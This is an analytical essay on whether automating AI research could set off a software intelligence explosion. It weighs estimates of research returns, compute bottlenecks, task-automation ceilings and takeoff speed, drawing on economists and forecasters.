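The best-known measurements of this effect come from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one makes. They found that across a range of industries, products and firms, the number of researchers had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* cites their finding that across the American economy, the number of researchers had grown to 23 times its 1930 level while economic growth had stayed level or slowed.

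The chip figures alone do not support sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often cite this work. Chip density doubled about 22 times over roughly 45 years, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore brought about five doublings of density. The return on research effort was far lower across the whole economy. If output grew by 2% a year from 1930 to 2015, it doubled about two and a half times while the number of researchers doubled four and a half times, so each doubling of effort brought about half a doubling of output.

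Ideas became harder to find both in chip development and in the economy as a whole. If machines had done all the research, and their number had grown in proportion to the results, chip progress would have accelerated, because the number of researchers would have grown faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economic growth would have slowed, because there the difficulty would have grown faster.

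The figure of five is too high to apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research by company spending, which covered equipment as well as people. Extra researchers would have achieved less if they had to share the existing equipment.

### Deriving r

By the rough calculations above, r (the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort) is about 5 for chips and 0.5 for the economy.

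To see why 1 is the critical value of r, suppose an AI company has automated all of its research and keeps the same chips. Whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, so twice as many researchers finish it in less time than the last one took. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research, so twice as many researchers take twice as long.

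The algebra is short. Let A be the level of the software and C all the research effort so far. By the definition of r, A is proportional to C^r. Effort per month, E, is the rate at which C grows, which gives

growth rate of A ∝ E × A^(−1/r)

The last factor represents the rising difficulty: the better the software already is, the less a month's effort improves it in percentage terms. After full automation on fixed chips, E is proportional to A, so

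growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, which makes the exponent positive, and slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the same threshold. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first four doublings | Time for a thousandfold gain |
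|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | About 20 months |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | About 500 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 20 months. No real system can do this, so the formula must stop applying at some point. It still shows that nearly all the time goes into the first few doublings.

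Values of r close to 1 give less dramatic results. If the first doubling again takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes about three years when r is 1.2 and about seven when it is 0.9. Two forecasters with these estimates would disagree about whether progress will accelerate, but both would expect a thousandfold gain within a decade of full automation.

### Estimates from past research

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so economists and forecasters estimate r from the work of human researchers. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, research effort must have risen just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every eight months while the number of researchers doubled every 16 months, r would be 2.

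Eth and Davidson (2025) make this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They use measurements of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science for efficiency, and the number of human researchers in each field for effort. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They conclude that the feedback loop would probably overcome diminishing returns once AI can do all the research. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which reaches a similar conclusion.

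The later estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Its central values for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1. Each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before at the lowest value in these intervals, 0.38, and about 0.6 times as long at the highest, 3.21.

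Even an exact value of r would not fix how sharply progress accelerates. The formula above assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Chan and colleagues allow for other possibilities by raising effort to a power λ and using a separate exponent, β, for the rising difficulty:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

Here r is λ divided by β. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three areas, so r is about 1.4. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The simpler formula with the same r gives 82%, so progress accelerates more slowly.

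The average value of λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. The value may be too high because computing power grew at the same time and the calculation includes its effect in the researchers' contribution.

### The case for weaker returns

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in the autumn of 2026. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they show that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

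The rising cost per unit does not by itself show that returns are too weak for an explosion. Even if r were 2, which would be high enough for one, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.41 times as much research as the one before. Much of the spending also goes on chips, so total cost is a poor measure of how much harder the researchers' own work has become. The estimated model is therefore the stronger part of their case, though like every such model, it relies on an assumption about how much of past progress came from researchers and how much from their computers.

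Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. On a scale where 1 is just strong enough, that puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. The two scales are not strictly the same, because Naam includes diminishing returns at every step of the loop, including in how much better at research an AI becomes when its software improves. He calls for better data and says he may be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

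Wu and colleagues (2026) also study the loop as a whole in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI adds 0.8% to research effort, and a 1% increase in effort improves AI by 0.9%. The product is 0.72, so an initial 1% gain in AI leads to a further gain of 0.72%, then one of about 0.52%, and later gains keep shrinking toward zero. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

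Wu and colleagues' rough calculation with existing data puts the loops below the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger. This is compatible with an r above 1, because the calculation describes current conditions, in which people still do part of the work, whereas r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all of it. Whitfill is an author of both this paper and the estimates that put r above 1.

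### Why the same history fits both views

Both camps use the same few decades of research and get different values of r, partly because software efficiency is hard to measure. OpenAI and Epoch AI each estimated how quickly image-recognition algorithms had improved. OpenAI tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine months. A forecaster who gets an r of 3 from Epoch AI's figure would get only 1.7 from OpenAI's, assuming the same number of researchers.

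"Efficiency" can also refer to the computation needed to train a model of a given ability or to run it, and better software may reduce either. The computation needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a company can fit on its chips, but the existing estimates of r use training computation. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. At those rates, the price halves about three to ten times a year, so an estimate of r based on these prices could vary threefold with the choice of task.

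An AI that becomes more efficient on a benchmark may not become a better researcher. Wu and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broader ability to do economically valuable work. If AI improved only its own narrow capabilities, the measured returns could look strong while its usefulness elsewhere barely changed.

The growth of computing power causes the most serious ambiguity. Suppose that in one field efficiency doubled twice a year, the number of researchers doubled once a year and their computing power doubled twice a year. An analyst who credits all the progress to the researchers divides two by one and gets an r of 2.

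Another analyst thinks that people and computers contribute equally. She estimates that the combined input doubled 1.5 times a year, so one doubling of both inputs brings 1.33 doublings of efficiency. After full automation, however, the number of researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the researchers alone has half the effect of doubling both inputs, which gives an r of 0.67. She therefore predicts a slowdown, while the first analyst predicts an explosion from the same observations.

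The EA Forum's automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post makes a similar comparison using estimated growth rates. Returns appear to be above 1 before compute's contribution to research is counted. Attributing about two-thirds of the contribution to compute cuts returns about threefold, to below 1. Historical growth rates cannot also show how well researchers could manage with less compute for experiments, as long as labor and compute keep rising together.

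Some past discoveries also brought large gains only because computing power was growing. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves results a lot when developers train models with a lot of compute, but relatively little when they don't. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out progress made after a model's initial training, including better tools and better ways of using them. The count of researchers can be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count people who have published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. This distorts r only if the number of people missed grew at a different rate from the number counted.

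*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) tests several methods of estimating research returns, using data on American productivity, computer chess and other areas of software. It concludes that statistical techniques cannot fully overcome poor measurement or doubt about which model is right. An experiment could separate the two inputs more directly. For example, a company could randomly assign different amounts of computing power to similar teams and compare how much they improve the same software.

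### A million researchers at once

Historical estimates also come from research fields that grew gradually. Full automation might multiply the number of researchers by a thousand in a short time, and the extra workers would help less if research tasks had to be done in sequence. For example, a team cannot build on an experiment's result until the experiment is finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the ability to divide up research matters much more when research inputs grow extremely quickly. A value of r above 1 estimated from past growth could therefore be a poor guide to what happens after such a jump. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

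Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, applies this objection to groups of AI agents. Agents working in parallel can get through many problems faster, but he finds that on harder problems the benefit of each added agent often shrinks very quickly and may fall to zero. The gains in the experiments he reviews are far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an explosion. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

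Naam's evidence counts most strongly against a workforce of many copies of today's models, but better software can also make each AI researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues point out that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If so, an improvement in ability could add more to research than the same improvement in running costs, and r could be higher than estimates based on headcounts. Neither side can test this directly because no historical data exists on researchers more capable than the best humans.

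### The ceiling on software efficiency

However high r is at first, it must eventually fall below 1, because any given task requires some minimum amount of computation. Chan and colleagues are uncertain how far away this limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient after AI takes over the research. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate these gains would take between 6 and 16 years. The earlier estimate of 10^13 by Davidson and colleagues falls within that range of efficiency gains.

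Returns would probably weaken well before the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero at the ceiling. Acceleration then ends when r drops below 1, after 29% of the tenfold gains between the start and the ceiling. At that point, software would be about 50 times as efficient as at the start if the ceiling is a millionfold gain, or almost 40,000 times if the ceiling is a 10^16-fold gain. These gains equal 1.7 and 4.6 years of progress at the recent rate of growth in effective compute.

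Software would keep improving after that point, quickly at first because research would be much faster than it was at the start. But a forecaster who expects a software explosion to bring a decade's worth of progress must assume both that r is above 1 today and that the ceiling is distant.

Progress in other fields could also offset weak returns in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in each research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. In this model, the two effects can offset diminishing returns to ideas. An explosion of this kind would depend on the slower hardware loops and on a richer economy.

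### Gains that people have overlooked

Historical estimates of r are based on research by humans, who may have missed many easy improvements. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is unusually good at finding such improvements, and his main evidence is from mathematics. He writes that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He attributes this kind of success to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, and he thinks AI research will reward the same strengths.

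Overlooked gains would matter even if normal returns were weak. Suppose r is 0.5, a company's next doubling of software efficiency would normally take six months, and its AI quickly finds overlooked improvements that make the software ten times as efficient. The company can now run ten times as many AI researchers, while the remaining problems are no harder than before, so the next doubling takes less than three weeks. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the last. The pace returns to its old level after a little over five months, but by then efficiency has risen another tenfold. In total, the software has become a hundred times as efficient in less than half a year, plus the time it took to find the overlooked gains.

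Mathematics may be a misleading guide to how large this stock is. A mathematician can publish a proof of any interesting open question, and each new theorem counts as a separate result, but improvements to AI software often overlap. Two ideas that each cut training costs by 10% may remove the same wasted work, so using both would save little more than using one. Ideas are also harder to check in AI research when a small experiment cannot show whether they will work in a large model.

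METR's NanoGPT experiment is one small test of Patel's view. Opus 4.8 improved on the volunteers' record by only about 1.5%, so it evidently did not find many easy improvements that they had missed. But many people had already searched this problem thoroughly, and larger gains may remain where researchers have tried fewer ideas.

Some of the progress Patel expects requires more labour rather than new ideas. Models practise on simulated tasks called reinforcement learning environments, and he predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more of these than companies have now. People already know how to build them but have not had time to make so many. Returns would still diminish if new environments taught skills a model already had, though a company could delay this by moving on to work its models still do badly.

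## Scarce compute and tasks that AI cannot yet do

An AI company that automated its research could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, but they would have to share the chips the company already owned. Suppose those chips can run 100 large experiments at a time, and a thousand human researchers already keep them busy. A million AI researchers could propose a thousand times as many experiments, but nearly all would have to wait. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for the experiments.

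In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute: running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models. A shortage of compute for any of them could hold up progress, but most of the dispute is about experiments. The fourth premise also fails if people have to keep doing some research tasks themselves, because human work, rather than compute, would then limit the pace of research.

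### How far labour can replace compute

More careful thinking can make up for some missing experiments, and the size of the speed-up depends on how many. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With K for compute and L for research labour, it is

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters at the start, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort to any level. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and effort approaches a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

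Suppose compute K and labour L both start at 1 with equal weights, and automation multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. Compute contributes 0.5 to the sum and labour contributes half the square root of 1,000, or 15.8. Squaring the total of 16.3 gives 266 times the original effort. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and labour's term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0005. The sum is 0.5005 and its inverse is about 2, so the same increase in labour only doubles the effort.

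| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 266 | About 250,000 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 (weak complements) | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 (stronger complements) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an elasticity of 0.83 and gets a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

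A ceiling of 30 rules out endless acceleration but allows a large burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months before automation, r is 1.4, and automation immediately raises research effort to 30 times its old level. Efficiency then rises almost 120-fold in about a year before the growing difficulty of research slows progress to its original pace. That increase would ordinarily take nearly three and a half years. With a ceiling of 2, the company gets only eight months of ordinary progress in six months.

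The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute, which nobody has measured well. At an elasticity of 0.83, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 100,000. A low γ means that labour is the scarcer input today, which is possible because companies' computing power has grown much faster than their staff. Anyone who quotes a ceiling of 30 is therefore also assuming that compute and labour are about equally scarce now.

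### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. They begin by working out what a software explosion requires at each value of σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as it must when compute is ignored.
- If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With a weight of one-third, r must be above 3.
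- If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, even a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion.

They estimate σ from companies' spending choices. A company that wants to do research cheaply will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the size of this response measures how well one input replaces the other. If relative wages rise tenfold, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about three times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 2.58 will use about 380 times as much. The data are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

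With compute measured in raw computing operations, the estimate is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, so they were probably using it to replace labour.

Whitfill and Wu then measure compute by the number of experiments it can run at close to the scale of the company's largest model. Suppose a company has 300 units of compute for research and uses 900 to train its largest model, and a few years later the figures are 30,000 and 90,000. Its research compute has grown a hundredfold, but it can still run only a third of one full-scale experiment. By this measure, the price of experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they had no good replacement for it. With this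 measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The opposite conclusions therefore come from different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. The spending data do not show which assumption is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Instead, they used a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments is constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

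The estimate from raw compute is also uncertain. Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks put it between about 1.5 and 2.8, but it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, although it is slightly below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements.

### Small experiments, better experiments and cheaper ones

Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If experiments of that size were always enough, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full scale.

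A fixed saving of this kind does not change the conclusion if compute and labor are complements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can always test at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number still does not grow with the AI workforce. For progress to keep accelerating, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, so that a thousandth of full scale is enough this year and a ten-thousandth next year. They might manage this, since designing informative small tests is itself a research problem.

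Past discoveries offer evidence for both sides. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power needed to develop 36 innovations used to train the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. For the innovations that needed substantial computing power, the requirement doubled every year.

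*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much compute particular innovations save. The researchers retrained older model designs with and without certain improvements, then extrapolated the results to large training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Such changes can look modest in a small test, so a company may have to use a lot of compute to learn which ones matter.

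These findings are compatible, because half of all innovations can take little compute to discover while a few that take much more provide most of the gain. GPT-4's predictability is also weaker evidence than it appears, because forecasting how a known design will perform with more compute is easier than finding out which of a hundred new designs will work best at full scale. But researchers can test a new design at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows. If AI researchers learn to read such trends reliably, they will need little compute to find even the improvements that depend on scale.

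Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to choose and run experiments better. The AI researchers could find bugs before a run begins, stop it once the answer is clear, and compare each result with everything already known. If the company learns something from only one in ten of today's experiments, perfect selection would make the same chips ten times as productive. This gain is large but happens only once, so scarce compute would still limit progress, though at a higher level.

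Poor experiments seem to hold back current AI agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex produced research papers from eight starting ideas, first on older chips and then on H100s with a matched budget. The faster chips brought no consistent improvement, and the score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers conclude that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments. We can't infer from this what would limit a million expert agents, because a company notices a shortage of chips only once it has more good experiments than it can run.

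A further reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If a future researcher can train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run far more experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this gain, because the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful. Experiments on a model the size of GPT-3 are useful only if researchers can still learn something from them about the largest models.

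Some improvements may need few large experiments. Eth and Davidson mention better prompts, short additional training and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. They also suggest that AI researchers might move to a kind of AI that engineers design explicitly instead of training. They concede that such workarounds could slow progress, and that past researchers often found easy gains because growing compute let them explore new scales. To account for fixed hardware, they lower their rough estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range that allows for either an explosion or a burst of progress that fades.

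### The slowest remaining task

Suppose a research project consists of 100 necessary tasks of equal length, and AI can do 90 of them instantly. People still have to do the other ten, so the project takes a tenth of the original time. Making the AI faster or running more copies of it doesn't shorten the project any further. If AI learns to do nine of the last ten tasks instantly too, the project can be finished in a hundredth of the original time.

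The ceiling is higher if more work on automated tasks can partly make up for less work on the others. A team might run many extra tests, for example, to compensate for a hurried human judgement about which design to try. With σ now standing for the elasticity between tasks, and with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

(1 / share of tasks left to humans)^(1 / (1 − σ))

times as fast as it would with the same people and no AI.

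| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if every task is essential (σ = 0) | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | About 370 |
| 99% | 100 | About 130,000 |

Automation can accelerate progress despite the ceiling if it raises the ceiling faster than research gets harder. Suppose every task is essential and each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. If the share of tasks left to humans halves with each doubling, the ceiling doubles and the pace can hold steady. If the share falls by two-thirds each time, the ceiling triples and progress can accelerate. If it falls by only a quarter, the ceiling rises by a third and progress slows.

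This works only if the share of tasks done by people keeps falling. If people permanently kept 2% of the tasks, perhaps because a company insisted on approving every large training run, the ceiling would stop rising at 50 when σ is 0.

### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a test from this race. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, objects to models that treat researchers as interchangeable. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

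Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Each 1% improvement in AI technology must raise the technology's growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, no matter how advanced the technology is. A jump to a faster but steady rate of progress doesn't count, so the definition is stricter than the one Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use.

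In the model, better AI can do a larger share of research tasks (capability) and produces more research output per chip on those tasks (efficiency). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

Take a company with 1,000 human researchers and an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. If its AI can do half of the tasks and supplies as much labour as a million people, the human tasks still limit the company to the output of about 5,900 researchers, so a more efficient AI would barely help. If its AI can do 99% of the tasks but supplies only as much labour as 9,000 people, the limit is the company's total labour, equivalent to 10,000 researchers, and a more capable AI would barely help.

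Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its returns:

- **Efficiency returns** are r, applied to the compute needed to run AI researchers.
- **Capability returns** are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If either value is below 1, that side eventually grows too slowly to support the next, harder round of research. Progress on the other side cannot make up for this, so whether an explosion happens depends on the smaller value.

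Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. If returns were about 6% lower, the model would not produce an explosion.

To estimate capability returns, he assumes an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. He combines METR's 131-day doubling time with the range of task lengths in METR's tests and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. Software accounts for a little under half of the horizon's growth, and the rest comes from more training compute, which the model holds fixed. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

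Both central values are above 1, but the 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and an explosion followed in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its returns were lower than capability's in 80% of the draws.

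Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli averages four estimates of that rate. The estimate based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of ability implies returns of about 1.4, while the one that counts only the scale-independent gains from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies about 0.1. If most algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, the lower figure may be closer to what a company with a fixed stock of chips could expect.

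The high capability returns depend on METR's tasks being a good guide to real research. With the other inputs unchanged, the returns would fall below 1 if the time horizon took 15 months or more to double. Tadepalli notes that on METR's tests, horizons at 50% and 80% success grow equally fast. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks suggest a doubling time of about five months at 50% success but around 20 months at 80%, though this last figure is very rough. If automation requires high reliability, tasks that AI cannot yet do could therefore be a more serious obstacle than he estimates.

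He also leaves out compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His model therefore cannot be used to rebut Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate, and a company could pass both of Tadepalli's tests and still run short of chips. The model errs in the other direction by barely accounting for AI with better research judgement than any human. It counts such an AI only as more efficient at a task the AI could already do.

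### When the chips improve too

These limits are tightest when the amount of hardware is fixed. If AI also improves chips quickly enough for computing power to keep pace with the AI workforce, progress can accelerate even where adding researchers alone would not be enough to speed it up.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models this wider loop, in which better software helps chip designers and better chips help software researchers. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes explosive, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output. Growth also becomes explosive when tasks that are hard to automate create bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

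A small amount of automation outside software can therefore make a large difference to whether growth becomes explosive. But six years is much longer than the months that some forecasters expect from software alone, and the simulation's result depends on assumptions that can't be tested against past explosions, since there have been none. A forecaster who believes compute will stop the software loop could accept this result and expect a later explosion, at a speed that depends on the supply of chips and power.

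### What to look for inside the companies

Companies already have much of the data that could help show which of these views is right. The most useful record would list, for each improvement a company adopted, the smallest experiment that revealed its value and the size of the company's largest training run at the time. If the experiments become an ever smaller fraction of the largest run, compute is a weak obstacle. If the fraction stays constant, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is closer to the truth. The record should also include ideas that looked good in small tests but failed at full scale, because a list of successes alone would make small experiments look more reliable than they are.

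Spending would provide another test. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Suppose better software cuts the cost of AI research labour to a tenth, while a useful experiment costs as much as before. A company with an elasticity of 2 would then spend ten times as much on labour relative to experiments. One with an elasticity of 0.5 would cut that ratio to about a third, because it could buy enough research labour for less and would spend the savings on experiments. METR saw no sign that compute for experiments would significantly hold back Anthropic in the next twelve months, but a shift in spending towards experiments could warn of such a constraint before progress visibly slowed.

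The speed at which the human share of the work shrinks is the important figure for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Anthropic has divided its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. According to Tadepalli, it has published only the totals. The full list would show whether the tasks left to people keep changing as AI takes them over, or whether the same few always remain. A fall in the human share from 20% to 10% and then to 5% would support rapid automation, while a fall from 20% to 12% and then to 11%, with people still choosing the research direction each time, would suggest that automation is close to its ceiling.

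## How fast progress would be after full automation

Two forecasters who expect automated AI research in the same month may still expect superintelligence decades apart. They can disagree about how much progress lies between the two milestones, and about how fast AI researchers would make it. Suppose the gap would take human researchers 20 years, and AI covers the first five years' worth at ten times their pace, in six months. The rest depends on whether the AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder:

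| Change in pace after each five years' worth of progress | Time for each five years' worth | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | 11 months |
| Stays the same | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months | 2 years |
| Halves | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | 7.5 years |
| Falls by two-thirds | 6, 18, 54 and 162 months | 20 years |

In the bottom row, AI starts with a burst of progress and still takes as long as people would have.

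"Slow takeoff" also used to mean a gradual takeoff, in which early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones a lot, as Scott Alexander explains in his 2023 post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. A "fast" takeoff meant a sudden jump, perhaps from a single insight. Because a gradual takeoff can still be over quickly, Tom Davidson dropped these terms and estimated how long takeoff would last. In his 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

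### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. If the factor itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises fast enough, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
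| Faster than exponential, but always finite | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Singular | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | Infinite |

The singular series equals 5 divided by the number of years left. It stays below the exponential series until about two months before the end, and it overtakes the middle series only in the final hours. Growth can therefore be slow for most of the period and still end in a singularity.

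Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. But he explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a model with a singularity may still describe much of the rise in capability well.

The standard economic formula cannot produce the middle series, because it makes software reach infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. Suppose AI capability grows by 10% a month when it stands at 10, by 20% a month at 100 and by 30% a month at 1,000. The growth rate rises forever, but capability is finite at every date. This could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number.

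Ord concedes that very few formulas of this kind produce growth between exponential and singular, but he thinks such growth is more likely because each round of improvement takes time.

### Generation time

A round of AI improvement can take months or years, and a smooth growth curve hides that delay. Audio feedback also grows in steps, because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone before each new round. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second. People barely notice steps that short, so a smooth curve describes the growth well enough.

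Ord's argument depends on this delay, the generation time. If it never falls below a week, at most about 52 rounds fit into a year. Even if each round brings an enormous gain, 52 finite gains add up to a finite total. Progress can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time has to approach zero.

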